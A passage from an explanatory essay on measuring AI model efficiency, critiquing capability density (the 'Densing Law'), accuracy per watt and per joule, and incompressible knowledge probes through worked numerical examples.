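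The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. A later version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports that its doubling time was about 3.5 months, based on 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025.

### Accuracy per watt

Other researchers still use a plain ratio. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) divide a model's average accuracy by the average power its hardware draws while answering. They tested more than 20 models small enough to run on local machines, using eight kinds of processor and about a million questions and chat requests.

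| Year | Best local model and processor | Success rate | Accuracy per watt | Implied power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B on a Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B on an RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.0018 | 271 |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B on an Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.0042 | 171 |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Better models account for a factor of 3.1 and better hardware for 1.7. The ratio causes no trouble in this series because each year's system dominated the previous one, meaning it was more accurate on the same set of questions and used less power.

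Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report that local models can handle 88.7% of the requests. This figure counts a request as handled if any of the local models answers it well, so it assumes a perfect way of choosing among them. No single model handled more than 71.4%.

The ratio is less reliable when accuracy and power fall together. An iPhone 16 Pro drawing about 12 watts scored roughly seven times as high as workstation graphics cards. It drew about a twenty-fifth of the 2023 card's rated power, so a phone could answer less than a third as many questions correctly and still have that lead. One of the tests offers ten choices per question, so a trivial chip that always picks the first option should get about 10% right. If it drew a thousandth of a watt, it would score 100 per watt, about 24,000 times as high as the 2025 system.

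Accuracy per watt also leaves out time. A machine that took an hour per answer would score the same as one that took a second at the same power and accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore also report accuracy per joule, which rose 18-fold. On that measure, Nvidia's B200 data-center chip beats the M4 Max by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3 when both run the same models, compared with 1.4 for accuracy per watt. These comparisons are fair uses of a ratio, since running the same model keeps accuracy nearly constant. But a chip that always picks the first option would still win on either measure. It would also win if the fraction were inverted, as in *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), because it would use the least power per unit of accuracy.

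### What the reference solver leaves open

Capability density handles that chip better, because the equivalent reference size approaches zero as a score falls to the level of guessing. But a trivial model that does slightly better than chance, perhaps by luck, could still get an enormous density. If it has one parameter and the fitted curve matches its score to a reference model of ten million parameters, its density is ten million. Xiao and colleagues avoid such cases by in effect setting a minimum threshold: they start with Llama-1, since most earlier open models couldn't achieve meaningful scores on their tests.

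The formula has the opposite problem for very good models. The reference models train on a trillion tokens, and with a fixed amount of text, increasing a model's size can't reduce its loss below a certain level. As a model's score approaches the score corresponding to that loss, its equivalent size and density grow without limit, even if the model itself is very large.

Density counts only parameters, so brute force in training can also raise it. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to more and better training data. Llama-1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. Chan and Sturgeon (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, ask whether the trend might simply reflect more and more computation devoted to small models. Xiao and colleagues suggest a future version of the measure that would compare the computation each model needs to produce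 its answers. This would penalize long chains of reasoning but still leave out the computation used in training.

The choice of test also matters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on obscure facts, such as the founding years of little-known institutions. A model can't work these out, so it has to store them, and estimates of storage capacity range from about two to four bits per parameter. If density on this test had doubled as fast as on the others, accuracy at a given size should have risen by 1.29 percentage points a month. Across 100 models, it rose by 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Chan and Sturgeon reran an earlier version of the analysis in several ways and also found no meaningful rise. They add that this doesn't refute the trend on other tests, where models of a given size have often improved dramatically.

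Equivalent sizes are also hard to estimate because of diminishing returns. When large increases in size add only a few points, a small error in the score becomes a large error in the estimated size. On the curve in Li's original analysis, scoring a model five points too high more than doubles its estimated size. Chan and Sturgeon found that the published method rounded negative scores up to zero and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. They don't trust the new figure either, and Li now gives broad ranges.

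Even with perfect measurements, a different reference family can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters scores 40% and one with 100 billion scores 55%. On the invented curve above, the larger model is equivalent to a reference model with about 32 billion parameters. Its density is therefore 0.32, and it ranks below the smaller model, which has a density of 1. If each tenfold increase in size added only 5 points to the reference models' scores, the larger model would be equivalent to a reference model with a trillion parameters, and its density would be 10.

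Like the price per operation, the slope of the reference curve determines how much extra size a better score can justify. The price was a free choice, but researchers can measure the slope once they have chosen a reference family and a test. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that both of these choices affect how fast density appears to grow.
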